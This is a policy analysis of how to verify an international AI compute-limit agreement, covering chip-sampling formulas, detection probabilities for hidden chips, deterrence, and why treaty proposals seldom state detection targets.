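Other articles would help inspectors enforce these rules. Under Article IV(5), anyone training a model with more than 10^22 FLOP could use only methods from an approved list, so an unfamiliar technique in a declared run would suggest someone had done forbidden research. Article IX allows interviews with researchers, checks on where they work, and American and Chinese auditors inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced models. States could plausibly keep track of that many people.

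But many more people could contribute. The same paper estimates that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences and that millions have at least basic technical knowledge. It also acknowledges that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could work on alternatives to today's methods. Enforcing a ban on research would therefore mean finding small teams instead of small data centres, and those teams may need no unusual building or electricity supply. A large covert programme would be easier to notice because more people could report it.

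The ban might work better than this suggests. If large gains only show up in large runs, the training limit would itself make breakthroughs harder to find, because a secret team with a few chips could not test its ideas properly. But if a few discoveries account for most progress, a single leak could undo years of successful enforcement. Companies may also have unpublished methods when the agreement begins, and a violator could use those without doing new research.

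Better data would be especially hard to restrict. Epoch AI thinks most of what people call algorithmic progress may be improvement in data quality. The MIRI draft regulates methods for selecting and generating data, and inspectors could examine the training data in declared runs. But they could not stop people from writing better textbooks or recording more scientific results, which a hidden project could then use.

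To keep a run that needs 10,000 chips today from needing only 16 within 20 years, a research ban would have to hold the yearly gain below a factor of about 1.4. Reducing the gain from threefold to twofold would only extend the time until 16 chips are enough from 5.9 years to 9.3. Koopmanschap and Barten leave the effect of research bans to future work. MIRI's draft gives no estimate of that effect, though the draft is meant to support a halt that could last for decades.

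## Which works put a number on the chance of detection?

Inspectors can calculate their chance of catching a violation on chips they know about, because they can examine a random sample. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, calculates how large the sample would have to be. For hidden chips, the published figures are mostly expert judgements, and some of the main verification studies give only qualitative conclusions.

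Shavit assumes an opponent that would gain from a forbidden training run but will attempt one only if it can still appear to comply. He takes this "covert adversary" from the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell. The opponent may be a government with skilled hackers and unlimited access to its own chips, but it won't openly turn inspectors away because refusing would suggest guilt.

### What the chips would record

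When a developer trains a large model, each chip holds part of the model's weights and updates them after every step. Shavit proposes that the chip's firmware, its built-in control software, interrupt the work at random moments and copy these weights to the owner's storage. If the moments were predictable, the owner could swap in harmless weights just before each copy. The firmware would also compute a hash of the copy, a short code that practically no other data would produce, so the owner couldn't later present different weights.

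Inspectors can't tell from a fragment of weights how much compute was used to train the model. The owner would therefore have to keep a transcript of every training run, including its settings, its data in the order used, and intermediate versions of the model. The inspectors would rerun short segments of the training on a sealed cluster that both sides trust and check that they lead to the recorded weights. They could then establish the run's total compute without seeing the owner's data or model.

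An owner with a laboratory can probably defeat the security features of any chip it holds. Shavit expects most such attacks to leave physical damage, so inspectors would examine some chips by hand, either in the data centre or at a neutral site. They would read the log, look for signs of tampering and check the serial number to confirm that the owner still has the chip.

### How large the sample has to be

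Inspectors don't have to examine every chip, because finding one that took part in a forbidden run is enough. If a share f of the chips took part and inspectors examine n chips at random, then

chance of at least one hit ≈ 1 − (1 − f)^n

If a fraction f of the chips took part, the chance that none of n randomly chosen chips did is about (1 − f)^n. If 1% of the chips took part, inspecting 230 gives a 90% chance of finding at least one that did. The table shows how many inspections it takes to reach the IAEA's "low" and "high" detection probabilities, and a stricter one of 99%.

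| Share of chips in violation | Inspections for 20% | Inspections for 90% | Inspections for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 22 | 44 |
| 1% | 23 | 230 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 220 | 2,300 | 4,600 |
| 0.01% | 2,200 | 23,000 | 46,000 |

The total number of chips doesn't appear in the formula. If 1% of the chips are in violation, 230 inspections are enough whether the owner has 10,000 chips or 10 million. But if the legal stock doubles, a run of the same size uses half as large a share of it, so inspectors have to examine twice as many chips.

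Inspectors also have to draw the chips individually from the whole stock. Suppose a forbidden run fills one of 1,000 equally large data centres. If inspectors examine 230 chips drawn from all of them, they have a 21% chance of picking at least one used in the run. If they save on travel by examining 23 chips at each of ten sites, the chance is only 1%, because they will probably not visit the data centre where the run is taking place.

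The rule also applies to pieces of computation. If inspectors rerun one in every 1,000 of a data centre's answers, they have a 90% chance of catching an owner who includes 2,300 false ones.

### Shavit's calculation

Shavit adds the size of the run to this rule, along with the possibility that a chip took part but recorded nothing. His formula is

inspections per period = [log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − b × w)] × (m ÷ T)

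Here p is the chance of detection that inspectors want, m is the number of days in an inspection period and T is the length of the run in days. The share of the owner's chips used in the run is b = H ÷ (a × T × C), where H is the size of the run in FLOP, a is the number of FLOP one chip performs in a day, and C is the number of chips the owner has. The chance that a chip in the run has recorded its weights at least once during the period is w = 1 − e^(−k × m), where k is the average number of records per day.

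Suppose an owner of 100,000 H100s secretly repeats the training of PaLM, a 2022 Google language model that took 2.56 × 10^24 FLOP. If an H100 performs 10^15 FLOP/s at full utilisation, as Shavit assumes, the run needs about 81 chips for a year, or 0.081% of the stock. If each chip records its weights every ten days on average, there is a 95% chance that it has done so at least once in 30 days. Inspecting one randomly chosen chip therefore has a 0.077% chance of detecting the run. For a 90% chance of detecting it within a year, inspectors need almost 3,000 inspections, or about 245 every 30 days. One month's inspections alone would have a 17% chance.

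The table gives Shavit's results for a 90% chance of detection. His caption gives the run length as 30 days, but the values correspond to year-long runs with inspections every 30 days. The last three rows are projections for larger versions of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model. A dash means the owner has too few chips to finish the run within a year.

| Training run | FLOP | H100s needed for a one-year run | Inspections a year, 1,000 chips | Inspections a year, 100,000 chips | Inspections a year, 10 million chips |
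|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 10 | 243 | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
| PaLM | 2.6 × 10^24 | 82 | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Chinchilla-280B | 9.9 × 10^24 | 314 | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| Chinchilla-1T | 1.3 × 10^26 | 4,030 | — | 60 | 6,020 |
| Chinchilla-10T | 1.3 × 10^28 | 412,000 | — | — | 58 |

A violator gains little by spreading the run over more time. With fewer chips, each inspection is less likely to find one of them, but the run lasts through more rounds of inspections. Shavit finds that even a run 100 times as long reduces the chance of detection by less than 5%. Using more chips for a shorter time doesn't help either, because the same number of records is spread over more chips.

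Owners could also collude, each contributing a few chips to a shared run. To address this, Shavit proposes an international inspectorate that treats all the world's chips as one stock. He estimates that it would need about 232,000 inspections a year to catch a run of about 10^25 FLOP among 10 million chips that are each three times as fast as an H100. If an inspector can examine 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

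Under the same formula, the number of inspections depends heavily on the training limit. If the world's 20 million H100-equivalents in April 2026 were all registered H100s, inspectors would have to examine about 1.5 million chips a year for a limit of 10^24 FLOP, which would take 1,500 people. For a limit of 10^27 FLOP, they would have to examine about 1,500 chips a year, which two people could do. Shavit assumes full utilisation, which overstates the work, because a violator at 40% utilisation would need more chips and so would be easier to catch. At 40% utilisation, the lower limit would require examining about 600,000 chips a year.

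#### What the 90% covers

Shavit's guarantee applies to runs of at least twice the limit. Weights that a chip records before the run reaches the limit are not evidence of a violation, since the owner could have stopped there. Inspectors therefore need time to find a record made after the run passes the limit. Shavit thinks missing a smaller violation may not matter much, because a model improves only slowly with additional compute. Inspectors who disagree can use half the limit in the formula, which doubles the number of inspections.

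He specifies a quantity (twice the limit), a time (30 days after the run ends) and a probability (90%). He gives no reason for choosing 90%, which he enters into the formula to calculate the number of inspections.

Inspectors who come once a month would probably discover a fast run only after the model was finished. A violator with 10,000 H100s, for example, would need only three days to reach a limit of 10^24 FLOP. The owner could have copied the model before they discovered it, and Shavit points out that such copying is undetectable. He suggests that inspectors who want to stop a run before it is complete could set their detection threshold at a fraction of the limit and take samples continuously. This would give them more warning of a run that lasts for months, but little warning of one that lasts three days.

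### The assumptions behind the calculation

The result depends above all on the inspectors having a complete list of chips, because random sampling can't find a chip that isn't on the list. Shavit wants an international consortium to keep this list as a directory of owners, much like the register that Koopmanschap and Barten describe. If chips went missing on the way to a buyer, the last holder would be responsible. He accepts that the system can't reliably detect runs small enough to be done on chips outside it.

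That lower bound could be high. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's total computing power. A directory compiled from legal sales would omit all of them, so inspectors could examine every listed chip and find no violation while about a third of the country's compute remained available for a secret run.

The calculation also assumes that inspectors recognise a forbidden run when they find its traces. In 2023 nobody had a secure way to check a training transcript. Researchers had proposed methods for a similar but easier problem, proving who trained a model, but others had found ways to fool those methods. If inspectors failed at random to recognise half of the chips used in a run, they could compensate with twice as many inspections. But a well-forged transcript would probably fool them on every chip in the run, so more inspections wouldn't help.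 Shavit suggests that inspectors keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does, so that a forger wouldn't know what to prepare for.

Laboratories also use AI chips for work such as climate modelling, and Shavit knows of no straightforward way for a chip to distinguish such work from training. Until someone finds one, some chips would have to be exempt from logging, and the guarantee would cover only the rest. An owner who could choose which chips were exempt would use those for a secret training run.

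The formula contains no false-alarm rate. Shavit's definition of a sound transcript check includes a small chance of rejecting an honest transcript, but he doesn't assign it a number. With 600,000 inspections a year, a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 would mean 60 false accusations, and the IAEA's usual maximum of 5% would mean 30,000.

### Figures for hidden chips

Inspectors have no known population to sample for chips that aren't on any list. The table below lists the figures and phrases that come closest to a detection probability, with Shavit's for comparison. Only some of them describe the chance of catching a violator.

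| Source | Figure or wording | What it describes | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | 90% | Chance of catching a run on known chips | Chosen target |
| Epoch AI | About a quarter; range 10% to 80% | Share of smuggled chips that investigators detect | Judgement, partly from tax evasion and fraud |
| AI Futures Project | 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute | Amount China could divert without unambiguous evidence | Model and judgement |
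| AI Futures Project | "Very likely" | Detection of a covert project with 500,000 H100-equivalents | Judgement |
| Astral Codex Ten | 98.5% | Share of existing chips that governments could locate | The AI Futures Project's estimate |
| Baker and colleagues (2025) | 90% | Confidence that a state is complying | Illustration |
| *Verification for International AI Governance* | "Appears possible" | Whether many agreements could be verified | Judgement |

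The 98.5% is the share of chips that governments would have found, not the chance that they would detect a violation. Multiplying it by Shavit's 90% doesn't give an overall chance of detection of 89% either, because a violator will do the run on the chips where detection is least likely. If the chance is 90% for registered chips and 10% for hidden ones, the violator will use hidden chips and face a 10% chance of detection.

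Epoch AI estimates that investigators detect about a quarter of diverted chips, which is the closest thing to a measured detection rate for hidden chips. The estimate reflects what prosecutors and journalists achieved, not what a treaty body with factory records could do. It is also a share of chips, and two cases account for most of the known total, so it doesn't show that a given smuggler has a one in four chance of getting caught.

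The AI Futures Project's range for Chinese diversion can be turned into a rough detection probability, although the group doesn't present it that way. An 80% interval normally leaves a 10% chance on each side, so there would be a 10% chance that China could divert more than 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. An attempt to divert that much would therefore be exposed about 90% of the time, and an attempt to divert 0.1% only about 10% of the time. The group's scenario assumes 200 million H100-equivalents for 2029, so 0.1% is 200,000 chips. This reading assumes that the risk of exposure, not a shortage of chips to buy, limits the diversion.

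The range covers only the diversion, which happens in the year before the deal. Monitors would have later chances to find the hidden data centre, which the group treats separately. In a public discussion, one of the scenario's authors wrote that a covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents would very likely be discovered even without new technology, but was less sure of this than of the situation in 2040. By then, the governments in the scenario are very confident that no covert project exists, because they have reliable lie detectors and can monitor AI without exposing private data. This confidence depends on governments carrying out the plan and on inventions that may not arrive.

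"Very likely" detection is easier to achieve under this plan than under a strict training limit, because a covert project would need more than ten years. If monitors had a 21% chance of finding it each year, independently of earlier years, they would have a 90% chance of finding it within ten years. The same monitors would have only a 2% chance of finding a secret run that lasted a month. In practice, the yearly chances wouldn't be independent, since a site that nobody has found in five years is probably well hidden.

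*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack and colleagues, deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. It concludes that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances, and could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. This conclusion is about whether a verification system could be built, but a state deciding whether to sign would also want to know how often the system would miss a violation.

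The nuclear record that Baker described in 2023 is encouraging, but it covers few secret programmes, and AI chips leave different traces. The satellite classifier's hit rate comes from one small sample.

### How high does the probability have to be?

A covert adversary weighs the possible gain against the risk, so cheating is deterred when

probability of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating

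To deter a state from cheating, inspectors need a detection probability greater than what the state hopes to gain divided by what it would lose if caught. If the loss is ten times the gain, a probability just above 10% is enough. If the loss is twice the gain, inspectors need more than 50%. If the loss is smaller than the gain, even certain detection won't deter the state.

This version assumes that the violator keeps the gain after being caught, as it would if inspectors arrived after the model was finished. If they arrive in time to stop the run, the violator loses the gain as well, and the required probability falls to gain ÷ (gain + cost).

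| Cost of being caught, compared with the gain | Probability needed if detection comes too late | Probability needed if detection comes in time |
|---|---|---|
| Half | No probability is enough | 67% |
| Twice | 50% | 33% |
| Ten times | 10% | 9% |
| 100 times | 1% | 1% |

Timely detection matters most when penalties are weak. If other states would respond only with mild sanctions, inspectors have to arrive before the training run is finished, no matter how good they are at finding violations afterwards.

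Nobody knows how much a violator would gain from a secret training run or how large the penalty would be if it were caught. The gain depends on what the violator believes about AI. A government that expects a superintelligence to give it lasting military superiority might accept almost any risk, while one that expects to lose control of the system would have nothing to gain. The penalty depends on how other governments respond and whether the evidence convinces them. A mismatch between a log and a transcript could come from a faulty chip, and a violator who can plausibly blame the hardware may face very little penalty. The condition therefore can't justify 90% or any other figure until negotiators estimate both the gain and the penalty.

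Whether a government cheats also depends on how likely it thinks detection is. It may overestimate the abilities of a rival's intelligence service and comply when it could have cheated safely, or underestimate them and cheat when it is likely to be caught.

A discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario covered a case with almost no chance of detection. One participant wanted Chinese officials and researchers to be constantly present in American AI laboratories, and Americans in Chinese ones, while both countries kept advances in AI from spreading. Another asked what would happen if the laboratories discovered an extremely efficient way to build a superintelligence. Both governments would know the method, and each could use it without the other noticing. Penalties don't deter a government that is sure it won't be caught, so the agreement would hold only if both were too afraid of the technology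 to use it. The second participant thought this was possible but would require much more conviction than signing the agreement.

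## Why do most proposals state no detection probability?

Most proposals that omit a detection probability give no reason for doing so. They mention obstacles to calculating one, and gaps in the research suggest others. But these obstacles mostly explain why nobody can estimate how well monitoring would work, not why so few proposals set a target. The IAEA picks a detection probability first, then plans enough inspections to reach it. Drafters of an AI agreement could also set a target before they know which methods would meet it, although they would have trouble checking whether monitoring for hidden chips had met it.

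### The reasons authors give

Scher and colleagues leave many details of their draft to annexes that negotiators would finalise later. They compare this with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which each country settled the details of inspections separately with the IAEA. In making this comparison, they discuss quantities and inspection procedures in general and don't mention detection probabilities. Leaving details for later also does little to explain why the draft has no detection probability, because it includes their best guesses for many other numbers. Notes in the draft list what the annexes should add, such as a more precise definition of an AI chip and methods for monitoring chip factories, but they don't include a detection probability.

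The drafters also admit that it is "hard to predict" how successful their measures would be, including against covert state-backed projects, which is a reason not to give an estimate. But they expect that world leaders may have to weigh the risk of a covert project building a superintelligence despite the agreement against the risk of ending the agreement and building one themselves. To compare those risks, leaders would need at least a rough idea of how often monitoring would miss a covert project.

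An appendix to the draft rates eleven ways of finding chips at six cluster sizes, but gives no probabilities. It marks a method as "very useful" or as "somewhat useful, but can't be relied on", or leaves it unmarked. Four methods are rated very useful for international checks on a cluster of 16 H100s: mandatory reporting, supply chain tracking, black market monitoring and whistleblower programmes. A cheating state would not report its own cluster, which leaves three. "Very useful" could mean that each method has a 50% chance of success, or a 20% chance. If the methods fail independently, the three together would find the cluster 88% of the time in the first case and 49% in the second.

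Koopmanschap and Barten cite secrecy as a reason, because what intelligence agencies achieve by combining all their methods is "hard to estimate from public information". This is a good reason for independent researchers not to offer a figure. It applies less to negotiators, who could ask their own agencies for an estimate but might not want to share it with the other side.

Wasil and colleagues accept that no single method is foolproof, so they rely on a "Swiss cheese" model, in which the strengths of some methods cover the weaknesses of others. They don't estimate how often a violation would escape all ten of their methods, and they say nobody yet knows how well some of the hardware-based ones work in practice. They name a way to evade each method, such as buying chips through shell companies, falsifying a data centre's logs or faking a chip's location. They leave to future research exercises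 in which one team plans how to hide a training run and another plans how to catch it. As described, these exercises are brainstorming sessions that could reveal weaknesses but would not produce a detection rate.

### Inferred reasons

None of these authors gives the following reasons for leaving out a probability. They are inferences from what the research lacks.

No published trial has had monitors search for clusters deliberately hidden for the test, so any probability of detecting hidden sites is a judgement. Making such a trial realistic would probably be harder than funding it, because a team of volunteers doesn't have a government's time, secrecy or control over witnesses. As with the satellite classifier, showing a 90% detection rate would take at least 29 sites. At the price Scher and colleagues give, the chips to put 16 H100s in each of them would cost about $15 million.

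Authors also disagree about what counts as a violation. A detection probability is meaningful only for a stated size of violation, so the four verification studies that leave the training limit open could have given a probability for each of several sizes, but not a single figure. Scher and colleagues specify a limit, but they would still have to decide how to count a training run spread over many sites. Suppose a state links 50 small sites, and monitors have a 5% chance of finding each one. If each site counts as a separate violation, the detection probability for each violation is 5%. If the whole run counts as one violation and finding any site exposes it, the probability is 92%, assuming the discoveries are independent.

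Correlated failures make small sites hard to find even with several methods, and they also make the combined detection probability hard to calculate. Suppose monitors use four methods. Half of all violators are careless, and every method catches them. The other half are careful, and each method has only a 20% chance of catching them. Each method therefore catches 60% of all violators. If the methods failed independently, the four together would catch 97%, but in this case they catch about 80%.

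The evasion techniques that Wasil and colleagues list suggest that the failures of different detection methods are likely to be correlated. A state could build its data centre inside a power plant to hide its electricity use. The plant's heat would probably also hide the chips from infrared cameras, so one decision would weaken two methods. Authors therefore can't multiply each method's chance of failure to get the chance that all of them fail. They could still state a minimum detection probability, since a combination of methods is at least as likely to succeed as the best method in it.

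### What past treaties specify

Drafters may also be following a tradition of leaving detection probabilities out of treaty texts. At a two-day research event in April 2026, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari used a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University to compare 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 arms control treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. Their paper, *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, reports who inspects and by what means, but not whether any treaty states a detection probability, so it doesn't show whether the tradition exists.

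The results suggest that an international organisation would be more likely to set such a number than states that inspect each other. In treaties between two states, the parties inspect each other in 95% of cases, and each can decide privately how much risk of cheating to accept. In treaties among many states, an international organisation inspects in 47% of cases. An organisation that plans inspections in many countries has a greater need for a common standard, and the IAEA adopted its numbers for that purpose. These organisations also use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. Engineers can test how often a camera or seal fails, and the organisation can use those tests to estimate a probability.

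Scher et al. and Wasil et al. cite treaty provisions that contain many numbers, but these describe how much inspectors may do, not how likely they are to detect a violation. The same is true of the numbers in the MIRI draft.

| Agreement | What the text specifies |
|---|---|
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 1987 | 13 years of inspections at designated missile production sites |
| New START, 2010 | 18 on-site inspections a year |
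| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, not in force | On-site inspections of areas up to 1,000 square kilometres |
| MIRI draft, 2025 | Up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, with access within 24 hours |

A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The limit of 20 inspections implies a detection probability only if the number of suspicious sites is known. If intelligence agencies had narrowed a search to 40 equally suspicious buildings, one of which contained a hidden cluster, inspecting 20 of them would give a 50% chance of finding it. With 200 such buildings, the chance would be 10%.

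Treaties can sometimes do without a stated detection probability by having inspectors check everything. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left. Under an AI agreement, inspectors could do much the same at the few factories that make advanced chips, but they could not check sites that nobody has found.

Proposals may also omit detection probabilities because governments can block the inspections that a quota requires, though this reason is also an inference. Under the MIRI draft, a challenge inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, so the United States or China could veto one on its own territory, although each could still use its own intelligence services against the other. Chemical weapons inspections have faced a similar problem. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, reports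 that the United States accused Russian forces of using chemical weapons in Ukraine, but the international body responsible for inspections opened no official investigation. Andersson Sundén and colleagues write that states have tended not to request challenge inspections when a great power protected the suspected violator. They suggest that unusual patterns in computing should trigger inspections automatically. Without such a trigger, the chance of detection depends partly on whether governments agree to inspections, which technical researchers are poorly placed to estimate.

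### How assurance can raise the demand for assurance

To raise the detection probability at another country's data centres, a government usually has to ask for more access, and access exposes secrets. The essay *Proving the Negative* (Daley, War on the Rocks, August 2026) argues that this can start a feedback loop in which better monitoring makes an agreement harder to reach.

Daley's opening example is the negotiation of a nuclear test ban in 1963. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspections would have provided assurance, but also opportunities for espionage. According to Daley, both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, rather than the results of a technical calculation.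 The parties could not agree on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

For AI, Daley imagines an agreement under which the United States and China must declare large training runs in advance and let monitors check them. The monitors might ask for chip inventories, network traffic and details of the workload. A rival could use the same information to learn how quickly the inspected country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which facilities do national security work. That country would therefore restrict access, which would leave more uncertainty about whether it was complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country would cite that uncertainty to demand a higher standard of verification. Meeting it would take more intrusive monitoring, which would increase the fear of espionage.

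Better analysis might not break this loop. An AI system that can find signs of a prohibited run in a data centre's records can also find other secrets in them. A rival could store the records and analyse them years later with a more capable system. A country that worries about this may offer less access as monitoring technology improves.

Daley supports the argument with history and arms control research but does not measure how strong the effect would be for AI. The loop is probably weakest for satellite surveillance, which doesn't need the observed country's permission. It should be strongest at declared data centres, where inspectors can also most easily calculate a detection probability. For random checks of registered chips, raising that probability from 90% to 99% takes twice as many inspections, and each inspection is another opportunity to learn something secret. The highest achievable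 probability may therefore not be the best one to ask for.

Daley's main remedy is to design monitoring that reveals compliance and as little else as possible, and to let the inspected country check what information the monitors collected and kept. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of other information in six limited verification tasks, but Daley concedes that nobody knows whether this approach would work for a whole agreement against a hostile state.

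### The case for and against publishing a number

Stating a probability would require authors to reveal their assumptions. To claim a 90% chance of finding 1,000 hidden chips within a year, they would have to say which methods would find the chips and how often each fails. Scher and colleagues defend numerical limits on training on the grounds that numbers prevent disputes over what qualitative language means. The same argument applies to detection, since one government might take "very likely" to mean 70% and another 95%. A number would also help governments set budgets, because they could decide whether a 99% chance of catching misuse of declared chips was worth twice the inspections needed for 90%.

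Agreeing on a number might also interrupt Daley's feedback loop, because opponents could no longer raise the standard without openly reopening the agreement. His own example gives some reason to doubt this, since in 1963 both sides had proposed exact numbers of inspections and still could not agree.

One objection to publishing a detection probability is that it can give false precision. A figure based on expert judgement can look like a measurement, and readers tend to remember the central estimate and forget the range. This objection comes from general reasoning, not from the proposals themselves. Authors can reduce the risk by giving only a range and saying what it is based on.

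The other objection is that violators can learn from a published number what monitors will tolerate. An official figure of 20% might encourage a state that had feared a 60% chance of detection, though a figure of 90% might deter a state that had guessed 50%. Inspectors would therefore prefer to publish only high figures, and states might learn to treat silence as a sign of weak monitoring. An inspectorate could avoid part of this problem by publishing the probability it aims for and keeping its methods and test results secret.

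Domestic opponents could also attack a stated number. Setting a goal of 90% means accepting that one violation in ten would go undetected, which sounds alarming if a single violation could lead to a superintelligence. Yet opponents have attacked verification without such a figure. The first Trump administration withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 partly because it considered the inspections too weak, which the deal's supporters said was false, according to Wasil. During the debates over a nuclear test ban, opponents pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion in a large underground cavity. Daley recounts that the technique was real, but opponents assumed it would be easy, while supporters stressed its difficulty and the other traces it would leave. Without an agreed standard, opponents can present any conceivable evasion as proof that an agreement is unverifiable.

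Daley proposes a compromise between secrecy and full publication. Experts whom both sides trust would test monitoring systems against evasion methods chosen in advance, and other experts would repeat the tests. The experts would keep sensitive methods secret but publish their conclusions with uncertainty ranges. He cites the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas that negotiators later used in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Testing for AI would need much shorter rounds, since Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months.

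A published range, such as a 60% to 85% chance of finding a cluster of a given size within a year, would claim less precision than a single figure and reveal little about how monitors search. Daley acknowledges that it would help only if both governments trusted the experts. Opponents could still quote the lower end, but a tested figure would be harder to exaggerate than a hypothetical evasion.

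## What would a complete detection goal look like?

For an agreement with a training limit of 10^25 FLOP, a complete detection goal could require monitors to find any hidden group of 1,600 or more H100-equivalents within four months after it starts computing. It could set the detection probability at 90% or more and allow monitors to wrongly flag at most 1% of compliant sites. This goal is an illustration, and nobody has proposed it. Negotiators could calculate the quantity and the deadline after choosing a limit and estimating how long monitors and governments need. They would have to choose the two percentages, and meeting both at once would be hard.

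### From a training limit to a deadline

At 40% utilisation, one H100 performs about 6.2 × 10^21 FLOP in six months, so about 1,600 of them would reach 10^25 FLOP in that time. These chips would draw 1.6 MW at one kilowatt each, or 2.1 MW based on the figure in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* of about 130 MW for 100,000 H100s. The hardware would cost about $50 million at the price Scher and colleagues give for 16 chips.

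The six months is the assumed time needed to find a hidden cluster and stop it. In its conversion times for nuclear material, the IAEA assumes that the violator has everything else ready, and it leaves out transport and final assembly. For AI, the equivalent is to assume that the building, electricity, data and code are ready before the chips arrive, so that only the computing takes time. Installing 1,600 chips also takes time, which gives monitors a small margin.

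If inspectors discover a diversion on the last day of the conversion time, nobody has time to do anything about it. Cochran objects that even the one-month goal is too short for the agency's staff to report to its Board of Governors and for the Board to go to the UN Security Council, let alone for diplomatic pressure to work. The deadline for detection should therefore be

time to detect = conversion time − response time

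The response time has to cover both confirming the violation and stopping it. How long that would take for AI is unknown, and Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis stops at detection. The illustration allows two months for the response, which leaves four months to find the cluster, but two months may be optimistic for a dispute between major powers.

If the response takes longer, monitors can either work faster or look for smaller clusters, as the table shows. In the last column, monitors still need four months, so the violator can compute for four months plus the response time.

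| Response time | Deadline for finding 1,600 chips | Detection target if monitors need four months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 5 months | 1,900 chips |
| 2 months | 4 months | 1,600 chips |
| 4 months | 2 months | 1,200 chips |
| 6 months | No time left | 960 chips |

If a government takes six months to act, its monitors therefore need to be able to find a cluster 40% smaller. Speeding up diplomacy could be a cheaper way to enforce the agreement than building better satellites.

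The four-month deadline works only for clusters close to the target. A cluster of 2,400 chips would finish in four months, so with a two-month response, monitors would have to find it within two. A cluster of 4,800 would finish in two months, before governments could stop it even if monitors noticed it on the first day. Monitors would have to detect anything larger before it starts computing, from missing chips or construction work.

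Nuclear inspectors have the same problem with large plants. Goldston, Walker and Glaser, at Princeton University, calculate that a state could produce 17 significant quantities of weapons-usable uranium a month, or about one every two days, by reconfiguring one eighth of a commercial enrichment plant. They recommend unattended instruments that prompt inspectors to follow up quickly. Large declared data centres would need something similar, because 10,000 H100s pass 10^25 FLOP in about a month.

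Cochran goes further and would forbid states without nuclear weapons to hold a significant quantity of plutonium metal, because nobody can detect its diversion in time. Gilinsky and Sokolski, in *Is the IAEA's Safeguards Strategic Plan Sufficient?*, distinguish between safeguarding, which gives outsiders time to prevent a bomb, and monitoring, which only reveals a diversion afterwards. They argue that, by this standard, the IAEA would have to admit that it can't safeguard reprocessing and enrichment plants, though it should keep inspecting them. An AI inspectorate could make the same distinction by stating which clusters it expects to find in time and which it would probably discover too late.

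### What searches alone could enforce

Negotiators could also start from what monitors can detect and work out the lowest limit that this would support. If searches find only sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, a smaller site could perform up to about 6 × 10^25 FLOP in six months with little risk of detection, and so could break any limit below that. The table repeats the calculation for other site sizes and for a two-year period. The smallest size corresponds to the largest data centre that the satellite classifier missed, at 3.2 MW, and the largest size allows for deliberate concealment.

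| Smallest site that searches find | Lowest enforceable limit, six months | Lowest enforceable limit, two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3,200 H100-equivalents | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 6 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 100,000 H100-equivalents | 6 × 10^26 FLOP | 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP |

The two-year column is probably more realistic. A site that is too small for satellites to find after six months will still be too small a year later, so the violator can keep running it. Even on the most favourable assumptions in the table, searches can't enforce the illustrative limit of 10^25 FLOP. They could support a limit of 10^27 if nobody concealed a large site.

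Lower limits have to rely on accounting for chips, which doesn't depend on the size of the site. But a target of 1,600 chips is only 0.008% of a world stock of 20 million H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators would be unable to account for around a million chips even after tracing most owners, which is more than 600 times the target. According to Astral Codex Ten, governments would miss 1.5% of chips under Plan A. With a stock of 20 million, that is about 300,000 chips, or nearly 190 times the target.

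The goal is therefore much more plausible for new chips than for those sold before the agreement. Even for new chips, the register would have to keep a running total of missing chips. The IAEA distinguishes an abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a significant quantity at once, from a protracted one, in which it takes many small amounts. A violator could divert 1,600 chips in one shipment or about 130 a month for a year. If inspectors tolerated a discrepancy of 200 chips each month and restarted the count from zero, they would never raise an alarm over the second method. The agency also warns that states may conceal missing material during an inspection by borrowing from another facility or substituting dummy items. To stop owners from doing this with chips, inspectors would have to check serial numbers and perhaps visit several data centres on the same day.

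### From several methods to one probability

The IAEA analyses each way a state could get a bomb as an "acquisition path", a sequence of steps that inspectors may be able to detect separately. In one of its examples, the state diverts spent fuel, secretly reprocesses it at a declared plant and converts the product to metal at a hidden site. To carry out a secret training run, a violator would have to acquire the chips, equip a building and run the chips for months. Chip accounting might reveal the first step, an informant the second and electricity records the third.

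Suppose these methods have hypothetical chances of 50%, 30% and 30% of detecting the cluster over six months. If they fail independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%, so the chance that at least one detects it is about 76%.

Detection also has to come in time. If monitors are equally likely to find the cluster in any month that it is still hidden, they have only a 61% chance of finding it within the first four months. If governments needed three months to respond, monitors would have to find it within the first three, and the chance would fall to 51% even with the same monitoring.

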